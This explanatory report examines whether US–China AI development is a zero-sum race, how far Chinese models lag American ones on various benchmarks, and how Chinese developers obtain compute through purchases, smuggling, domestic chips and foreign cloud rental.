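# Is AI development a zero-sum race between the United States and China, and how do Chinese labs reach near the frontier?

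## What is meant by an AI race between the United States and China?

The AI race is the usual name for the competition between the United States and China to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in these two countries build nearly all of the most capable AI models, and both governments expect the technology to strengthen their economies and militaries. The American government's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by describing the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance" and later compares the contest to the race to the Moon. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), a paper by two American law professors, quotes those lines to dispute them.

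In public, Chinese leaders emphasize cooperation. President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should be "a symphony of global cooperation", not a solo performance by one country, as AP's *Chinese AI Model Takes U.S. by Surprise* (2026) reported. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, had released a powerful new model, Kimi K3, shortly before he spoke, and AP thought the timing was unlikely to be a coincidence.

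### Three claims in one word

The word "race" combines three claims: that the two countries compete, that the competition has a finish line, and that one side's gain is the other's loss. One can be true while another is false. Two supermarkets can compete for the same shoppers indefinitely, and laboratories in two countries can race to develop a vaccine that will protect people in both, whichever finishes first.

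Few people deny that the United States and China are competing in AI. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 with a table comparing its scores with those of American models. But companies do most of the competing, often against others in their own country. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), the China specialist Kyle Chan describes a race among American laboratories to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a human can. Chinese developers may also be competing with each other, judging by share prices. *China’s Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout*, in The Straits Times, reports that after Kimi K3 appeared, shares in Moonshot's Chinese rivals fell sharply, Z.ai by 28 per cent and MiniMax by 16 per cent, while the American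 Nasdaq 100 index lost 1.5 per cent. Asian technology shares were falling anyway, so Kimi K3 cannot account for the whole drop.

An AI race has no agreed finish line. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon, because capabilities keep accumulating and rivals soon copy them. American officials who speak of winning also disagree about what it means. For some, it means reaching AGI. For David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, it means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Sacks is describing a market position, which a country can gain and later lose.

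In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen uses history to question the race metaphor. He points out that the Second World War would surely have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the atomic bomb first, but that coming second, or even fourth, seems to have mattered much less in the Cold War that followed. In his view, the metaphor suits AI only if AI will be a weapon more important than nuclear arms and the two countries are already in a struggle for survival like that of the 1940s. Both are large assumptions, though neither is absurd.

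People who believe that one side's gain is the other's loss seldom say so directly, and the belief shows more in what they object to. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 processors to China in return for a 25 per cent fee on the sales. Critics including Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of selling out national security, and Babic and Wong (2026) cite the episode as an instance of zero-sum framing. Yet both Nvidia and the American government would earn money from the sales. The objection therefore depends on a further premise, that what Chinese buyers did with the chips would harm the United States more than the sales benefited it. The premise may well be true, but it is a claim about consequences, and calling the situation a race does not establish it.

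Other critics reject the zero-sum premise. A paper on the website of Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that supply chains, researchers and open-source software still cross borders, so each country builds on the other's work. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* distinguishes four kinds of competition: a simple race to a benchmark, an arms race, a platform race and an innovation race. An arms race is zero-sum and relies on secrecy and denial. Platform and innovation races can have several winners, and success in them depends on how widely people adopt the technology. The paper places AI mainly in these two categories. The distinction is useful, but military and commercial uses draw on the same models, so a country could be in an arms race and a platform race at once.

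### Zero-sum, positive-sum and negative-sum

Suppose customers pay 100 million dollars a year for AI services, half to an American company and half to a Chinese one. If the American company takes 20 million dollars' worth of business from the Chinese one, its gain and its rival's loss add up to zero. A contest is zero-sum when this is true of every possible outcome. One side can then gain only what the other loses, so no outcome is better for both.

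Now suppose that better models attract new customers and the market grows to 140 million dollars, of which the American company takes 80 million and the Chinese company 60 million. They have gained 30 million and 10 million, so the changes add up to plus 40 million and the outcome is positive-sum. Suppose instead that each company spends an extra 15 million dollars trying to lure away the other's customers, but no customers switch. Each company is 15 million dollars worse off, so the total change is minus 30 million and the outcome is negative-sum. A rivalry in which all three outcomes are possible is not zero-sum, even if the two sides compete fiercely, because both would prefer the larger market to the wasted spending.

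Whether the competition is zero-sum depends largely on what one measures. In the market that grew, the Chinese company earned 10 million dollars more than before, but its share fell from 50 per cent to about 43. Both companies gained in dollars, but one could gain share only if the other lost it, because shares always add up to 100 per cent. Rank works the same way, since only one country can be first. A government that wants better medicine or higher wages from AI can therefore gain alongside its rival, whereas one that wants above all to stay ahead has a zero-sum goal. Military power is a harder case because an army's strength matters mostly in comparison with that of its opponents, so defence ministries have good reason to keep comparing.

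An AI race could also be negative-sum. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports experts' warnings that competition without cooperation carries cybersecurity risks that could be catastrophic for both countries.

### Models, compute and training

The kind of AI model at issue is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and the instructions for calculating with them. Given some text, the computer uses the parameters to work out a likely continuation, one word fragment at a time. Training sets the parameters. The computer predicts the next fragment of a text, checks the prediction against the real text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more probable. It repeats this across trillions of fragments. In post-training, which comes next, developers train the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning,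 in which they set the model tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems or programs that either run or fail, and adjust the parameters to favour the attempts that succeeded.

AI developers need compute, the processing power that AI chips supply, both to train a model and to run it each time a customer uses it. A company short of chips therefore has to choose between building its next model and serving the users of its current one.

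A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at a given date. A model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because better ones appear.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run and modify it. For example, Moonshot AI published the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), more than many laptops can store, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running the model on 64 or more AI chips. In practice, most people will use such a model through a company that has the hardware.

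With a closed model, the developer keeps the parameters and users send their requests to its computers. In the Brookings podcast, R. David Edelman, a technology policy specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to a recipe. The comparison slightly overstates how much open-weight models disclose. Users get the trained parameters, which they can run and modify, but the training data and much of the method may remain secret. Press reports often call these models "open source", although the term implies fuller disclosure when applied to ordinary software.

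### The developers

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while the Chinese industry has dozens of developers, some from unlikely places. The table lists the most relevant companies.

| Developer | Country | Best-known models | Kind of company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT, used in ChatGPT | Start-up |
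| Anthropic | United States | Claude | Start-up, founded by former OpenAI researchers |
| xAI | United States | Grok | Began as a start-up of Elon Musk's |
| Google | United States | Gemini | Division of a large firm (internet search) |
| Meta | United States | Llama (earlier models) | Division of a large firm (social media) |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V and R series | Start-up, once a hedge fund's side project |
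| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Start-up |
| Z.ai, also known as Zhipu | China | GLM | Start-up from Tsinghua University, now on the stock market |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax | Start-up, now on the stock market |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Division of a large firm (online retail) |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao; Seedance for video | Division of a large firm (TikTok) |
| Tencent | China | Hunyuan | Division of a large firm (messaging and games) |
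| Xiaomi | China | MiMo | Division of a large firm (phones and appliances) |
| Meituan | China | LongCat | Division of a large firm (food delivery) |

The last column separates start-ups from large firms, but some large firms fund start-ups. Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in Moonshot, whose models compete with their own. In the United States, Microsoft has put 13 billion dollars into OpenAI, and Amazon backs Anthropic. Gul counts companies that maintain their own model family, which is an easier standard to meet than building a frontier model. According to The Straits Times, Kimi K3 was the first Chinese open-weight model that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis placed ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's second-tier model, on some frontier tests.

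### How the idea of a race spread

The publication Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, warned that the United States was underprepared for Chinese competition. On 7 October 2022 the American government restricted China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips, citing their military uses (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons step by step before answering. On 26 January the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that beat the United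 States into space in 1957 (Hetzner, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, 2025). On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly 600 billion dollars in market value because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer of its chips.

American officials and Chinese state media described R1 differently. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, compared official statements and online discussion in the two countries. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, repeated the Sputnik comparison and treated R1 as a wake-up call. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua celebrated an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China ahead. American officials treated the Nvidia chips behind R1 as evidence that export controls were leaky, while Chinese state media treated them as evidence that the blockade had failed.

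Some of the people who spread the idea of a race stood to gain from it, though that doesn't make the idea false. Transformer, drawing on a research paper that its reporter co-wrote, lists companies that invoked China while they sought military contracts or opposed regulation. In 2017, for instance, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up; one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Edelman similarly thinks that policymakers in Washington often use the race to justify policies after the fact, but he thinks the idea is more deeply rooted in China's own politics and economy.

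On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which soon topped a public ranking for programming web pages and other things that users see. Sacks blamed American AI regulation and limits on data centres, and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race", according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026). But AFP's *China's Moonshot AI chases 'DeepSeek moment' with much-hyped model* (2026) noted that Moonshot's own launch post said Kimi K3 still trailed the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI overall, and that earlier in the year the American government had estimated the American lead at about eight months. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, finds that people in Washington keep describing China as catching up or even winning, although evaluations over the past year have repeatedly put its models behind. When she asked them how large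 a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

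## How far behind American models are Chinese ones?

Most estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese models between four and ten months behind the best American ones. The range is wide because some researchers test general ability and others only skill at hacking, and several compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index suggested Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage in quality, while David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months. These assessments conflict less than they seem to, since a gap of a few points on a test can take months to close.

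### How to calculate a lag in months

Evaluators compare models by running them on the same benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. To turn a Chinese model's score into a capability lag, they find the first American model that reached that score and count the time from its release to the Chinese model's.

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its comparison of the two countries covers models up to December 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released on 6 November 2025, scores 145.05. The first American model to score at least that high was OpenAI's o3, which was released on 16 April 2025 and scores 146.76. The lag is 6.7 months.

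That figure is imprecise. Epoch's margin of error puts Kimi K2 Thinking's score between 142.8 and 147.0. At 147.0, it would have scored slightly higher than o3, and the first American model to match it would date from the summer of 2025, making the lag only four or five months.

It also matters which Chinese model one picks. Alibaba had released a version of Qwen3 with almost the same score, 145.26, on 25 July 2025, just 100 days after o3. No Chinese model passed o3 in the rest of the year, so the lag grew again with every day that went by. For this reason Epoch calculates the gap afresh for each day. Since 2023 it has averaged seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. (The minimum is longer than 100 days apparently because Epoch counts from the last American leader that was no better than the Chinese model, in this case Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro of March 2025.)

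Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight model five ECI points behind the best closed one on 1 September 2026. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a rougher estimate of the gap is a little over four months.

A gap in points does not always convert neatly into a lag in months. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found open-weight models eight points behind closed ones on average. At 14 points a year, that would be a lag of about seven months, but the average lag it measured was four. This is probably because the frontier moves in jumps. One strong American release can open a gap of many points overnight, while the lag in months only starts to grow from that day.

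### General ability

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It concluded that the model trailed the frontier by about eight months.

CAISI treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighted five fields equally, and scaled the scores so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93 per cent of the time if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves it half the time.

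On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. In DeepSeek's own tests, it had matched GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were only about two months old. The table shows some of CAISI's results as percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
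| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimated from a sample) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro does well on the mathematics and science questions and badly on the first three benchmarks, none of which DeepSeek had included in its own report. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them to suit the result. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the low scores. CAISI is not neutral, since NIST, its parent agency, describes its work as part of securing American leadership in AI. But readers who doubt its eight-month estimate can see which tests it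 is based on.

In earlier evaluations, CAISI also found DeepSeek's previous models behind the best American ones. In November 2025, it judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but still behind the leading American models.

### Cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) July 2026 estimate of four to seven months covers only hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on simulated attacks against whole networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

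Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on the short tasks. On the network attacks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the 32-step attack it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier in this field. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

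GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, fared about the same. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch, reports that on a separate cyber version of the ECI, GLM-5.3 scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, presents what is probably the same figure as a gap in intelligence, which suggests general ability rather than cyber ability alone. The figure measures the time since closed models reached GLM-5.3's score, not how far GLM-5.3 scores below a newer model such as Claude Opus 5.5.

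A team at Anthropic found a shorter gap by looking at when a particular skill first appeared. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 29 September 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build a complete cyberattack tool without human help. Anthropic had announced the first model able to do so, Claude Mythos Preview, five months earlier. But on Epoch's index, GLM-5.3 matches models from before Mythos Preview. Both findings can be true, because a model may acquire a skill and still be worse at it, or worse at everything else. Anthropic sells a competing product, which is a reason to check its finding, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

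Kimi K3 has no comparable figure in months. AISI and CAISI jointly tested it on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, measuring how far it got towards exploiting each one. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but finished far behind the leading American models, which averaged 76.2 per cent.

### Artificial Analysis scores and the nine-month figure

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis combines several tests into its Intelligence Index and occasionally changes which tests it includes. On 1 September 2026, closed models held the top four places on version 4.1.1 of the index, and open-weight models held the next four. Mozilla puts the best open-weight model three points behind the leader.

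Soon afterwards Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3, which uses different tests. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 on the new version. In Mozilla's report, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single server had scored 52.6 on the earlier version. These scores don't show that the two models are equally good, because the new version is harder.

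The latest scores, which Ahmed gave on 27 November 2026, are 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. They come from version 4.3 or a later one. The 18-point gap is six times the September gap, but because the version changed, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase comes from Chinese models falling further behind.

Ahmed's article also suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation hold Chinese developers back. This is a projection from Mozilla's figure of three to six months, not a measurement.

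Mozilla's own central estimate of the gap is 4.4 months, based on data from METR, a research organization that rates models by the length of task they can complete half the time, measured in the hours a human would need. Mozilla estimates that closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can, and that the length closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, growing by a factor of 1.74 takes 5.5 × log₂ 1.74, or 4.4 months. The result depends on how well a smooth curve fits METR's uneven data. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and Tom's Hardware notes that its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

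### Why the estimates differ

Tuning to benchmarks is probably the main source of the disagreement. Developers can see the questions in public benchmarks, and training on similar questions raises scores more than it raises general ability. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* (June 2026). He thinks Chinese labs may be tuning their models to the tests unintentionally.

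How Kimi K3 compares with American models depends on the choice of tests. In the results Moonshot published, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Artificial Analysis ranked it behind both. American developers also choose which results to publish, and private tests are the obvious way to check their claims too.

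Several estimates, including those of AISI and Mozilla, use open-weight models as a stand-in for Chinese ones. This is reasonable because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, but OpenAI has also published open-weight models, and Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen3-Max. Leaving out Qwen3-Max would hardly change the gap in Epoch's figures for 2025, where it scored 145.28, practically the same as the best open-weight Qwen3. If Chinese companies begin to keep their strongest models closed, these comparisons will overstate how far behind they are.

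American companies sometimes delay releasing a model, which shortens the measured lag without any progress in China. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations so that they could repair their software first. CAISI's eight-month estimate covers only publicly released models, so it leaves out whatever American laboratories use internally. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, and outsiders cannot measure the gap between those and the American ones.

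The gap might be smaller if models were compared on the same budget. In AISI's tests, each attempt at the 32-step attack cost about 85 dollars with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one Claude attempt cost as much as about 70 DeepSeek attempts. But the saving depends on the American model chosen. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability, and found that DeepSeek's model ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

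The lag also varies by kind of work, and seems to be widest on long tasks. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 81 against 85 for Claude Opus 4.8 on a test of command-line work, but 13 against 26 on long programming projects. AISI's results on network attacks fit the same pattern. A company may notice little difference between the two countries' models when it uses them to answer questions, but probably will when it needs one to work alone for a day.

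### Has the lag shrunk since 2023?

Chinese models trail American ones by less than they did in early 2024. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the first Chinese model to surpass it on Epoch's index came out 14 months later, in May 2024. No later gap in Epoch's comparison was longer.

Part of that improvement has little to do with China, because GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model. Epoch AI calculates that it led the index for roughly a year, whereas no model since has led for much more than three months. OpenAI's American rivals were also slow to catch GPT-4, so measuring from the 14-month gap makes Chinese progress look greater than it was.

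Evidence since 2025 is mixed on whether the gap has narrowed. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for those it tested in 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence told clients that the performance gap had fallen to 6 per cent in June 2026, from 10 to 15 per cent over most of the previous year, Exame reported. Epoch AI, however, put open-weight models three months behind in October 2025 and four months behind in early 2026. CAISI's trend lines show an American lead of roughly eight months throughout.

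These movements are about as large as the measurement uncertainty, and a single release can shift an estimate by months. Comparisons that span several years are also difficult. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging every generation of models by one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once most models score near 100 per cent on an old test, as on the mathematics in CAISI's table, the test can no longer separate them, and the lag appears to vanish. It is therefore safe to say that the lag has shrunk since early 2024, but not that it is still shrinking.

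### Why a lag does not predict catching up

A lag of seven months means that the best Chinese model today equals the best American model of seven months ago. It does not mean that Chinese developers will catch up in seven months, because American models keep improving too. If both sides advance by 14 ECI points a year, the lag stays at seven months. If Chinese models advanced by 18 points a year while American ones advanced by 14, they would close the gap of about eight points in about two years.

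Public predictions often blur this distinction. In June 2026 Elon Musk wrote that he expected China to match the current frontier by early 2027, and Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, replied that it wouldn't take that long, according to Hindustan Times. Both were talking about reaching the American level of June 2026, so both could be right even if the lag stayed the same.

Small errors in the estimated rates of improvement greatly change predictions of when open-weight models will catch up with closed ones. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open-weight models can manage doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, but if their true doubling time were five months, it would take almost four years. Ahmed, who also starts from Mozilla's work, expects the lag to grow.

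Past rates may not continue. AISI cautioned that it could not tell from its result whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 has since acquired at least one of the skills that set Mythos Preview apart. Whether Chinese developers can stay that close depends partly on how many chips they can get.

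## How much computing power do Chinese developers have, and where does it come from?

Chinese developers have access to AI chips equivalent to about 4.6 million Nvidia H100s, according to a 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Analysts use the H100, an American chip released in 2022, as a unit of compute. IFP expects the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that IFP also estimates the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China.

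IFP's total includes Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips, and foreign chips that Chinese companies rent over the internet. Rented chips make up nearly a quarter of the total and smuggled chips a fifth, according to Hindustan Times. Those shares equal about 1 million H100s' worth of rented chips and 900,000 of smuggled chips, leaving some 2.7 million for Chinese-made chips and legal imports together.

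The newsletter ChinaTalk published a more detailed count, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in April 2026. It converts each chip into H100s by dividing the number of 8-bit operations the chip can perform per second by the H100's number.

| Source of chips | Central estimate, in H100s | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
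| Chinese chipmakers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rental abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Growth probably explains much of the difference between 2.8 and 4.6 million. Chinese officials put the country's AI computing power at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), and at 2,592 exaflops nine months later, a rise of 63 per cent, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second, which takes about 1,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or 500 at 8-bit. The later official figure therefore equals 2.6 million H100s if officials measure at 16-bit precision, or 1.3 million if they measure at 8-bit.

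A second ChinaTalk analysis also arrived at 2.8 million. It estimated that Chinese companies need about 558,000 H100s, then assumed that only 20 per cent of China's chips are at work at any moment. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the total depends heavily on that assumption. If the true share were 10 per cent, the total would be 5.6 million, and if it were 30 per cent, 1.9 million.

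### Chips bought legally

Nvidia has repeatedly designed weaker chips for China to stay within American export controls. Chinese companies could buy its A100 until the United States restricted it in October 2022. Nvidia then offered the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies bought about 116,000 H800s before the United States restricted those too, in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the arithmetic power of its H200. Chinese companies had bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, when the United States stopped the sales.

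Those 1.5 million H20s are treated as equivalent to only 224,000 H100s. That conversion is reasonable for training but understates how well the H20 runs models for customers, because the speed of that work depends heavily on how fast the chip reads its memory. The H20 has fast memory and, according to ChinaTalk, may even beat the H100 at this work.

An H200 would add far more. The Institute for Progress (IFP) describes it as essentially an H100 with more memory, so each counts as a full H100. Since January 2026, the United States has considered export licences for the H200 case by case. Sellers must show that American customers will not face shortages, and the chips must undergo independent testing in the United States. IFP calculated that unrestricted sales would shrink the American compute advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The result depends on how many chips Chinese companies would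 order and how widely developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips support but the H200 does not.

Beijing has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to make companies use Chinese chips, Hindustan Times reports, although large numbers of H200s are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong. But in 2026 the Chinese authorities officially exempted ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent from their restrictions on American chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Nvidia also shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of the year, down 44 per cent from a year earlier, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). IDC did not specify which products it had counted or whether they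 included smuggled ones.

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance reportedly hold large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, but the quantities are unknown. These chips should already be included in the totals above, which count chips sold. The stockpiles would let the companies keep training for a time if new supplies stopped.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. Epoch gives a 90 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

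Epoch made two estimates and combined them. The first starts from public allegations that sellers diverted chips to China, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100s. Epoch assumed that about a quarter of all smuggling becomes public, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent. After also allowing for false accusations and shipments that never arrived, it arrived at 530,000. The second starts from dealers in China, where selling such chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. After allowing for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, it arrived at 700,000.

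Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged diversion. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts had not yet ruled on most of the allegations when Epoch wrote. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100s because of the Supermicro news alone, so these figures depend heavily on what investigators uncover.

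The proven cases are much smaller. The Houston company Hao Global and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. Epoch lists 1,776 of these chips as having reached China.

In *Covert Compute*, written for the American nonprofit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used trade and procurement records to identify three smuggling routes: purchases by Chinese universities, shipments through South-East Asia, and companies with opaque ownership. Tom's Hardware reports that she found 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, in institutional purchases from July 2025 to January 2026, and $13.4 million worth of chips in South-East Asian shipments between 2022 and 2025. At those prices, the records cover perhaps several hundred chips. That is enough to confirm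 that the routes exist, but too few to confirm an estimate in the hundreds of thousands.

### Chips rented in foreign data centres

A Chinese company can rent American chips in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet, without importing them. American rules generally allowed this until November 2026. Cloud companies seldom disclose their customers, so it is hard to establish how much computing power Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would answer. King (2026) calculates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud compute could be adding more than 60 per cent to China's supply.

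Rented chips are especially useful for training, because a large model needs thousands of chips working together and rented chips are in bigger clusters than most Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November 2026, estimates that rental provides about a fifth of China's total compute but a third of what developers can use to train their most advanced models, equal to roughly 1.2 million H100s. In April ChinaTalk had expected slow connections to prevent large-scale training on rented chips. But distance matters little when the whole training run takes place inside one foreign data centre.

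Most of the known sites are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, where three data centres contain about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a disclosure by the House of Representatives that ChinaTalk cites. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, returned the applications without action. Approval would have added about as many chips as Chinese companies already rent.

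### Chinese-made chips

By ChinaTalk's count, Huawei, best known for telecoms equipment, supplies more than three-quarters of the domestic compute with its Ascend 910B and 910C chips. The rest comes from smaller makers, including Cambricon, Hygon, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin.

Huawei has almost caught up with Nvidia in China by number of chips. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips (28 per cent of the market) in the first half of 2026, against 678,000 from Nvidia (34 per cent). But Nvidia sells most of its chips outside China, including all those too powerful for an export licence. An Epoch AI estimate cited by ServerNews puts the combined computing power of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 at less than 4 per cent of that of the chips Nvidia ships worldwide.

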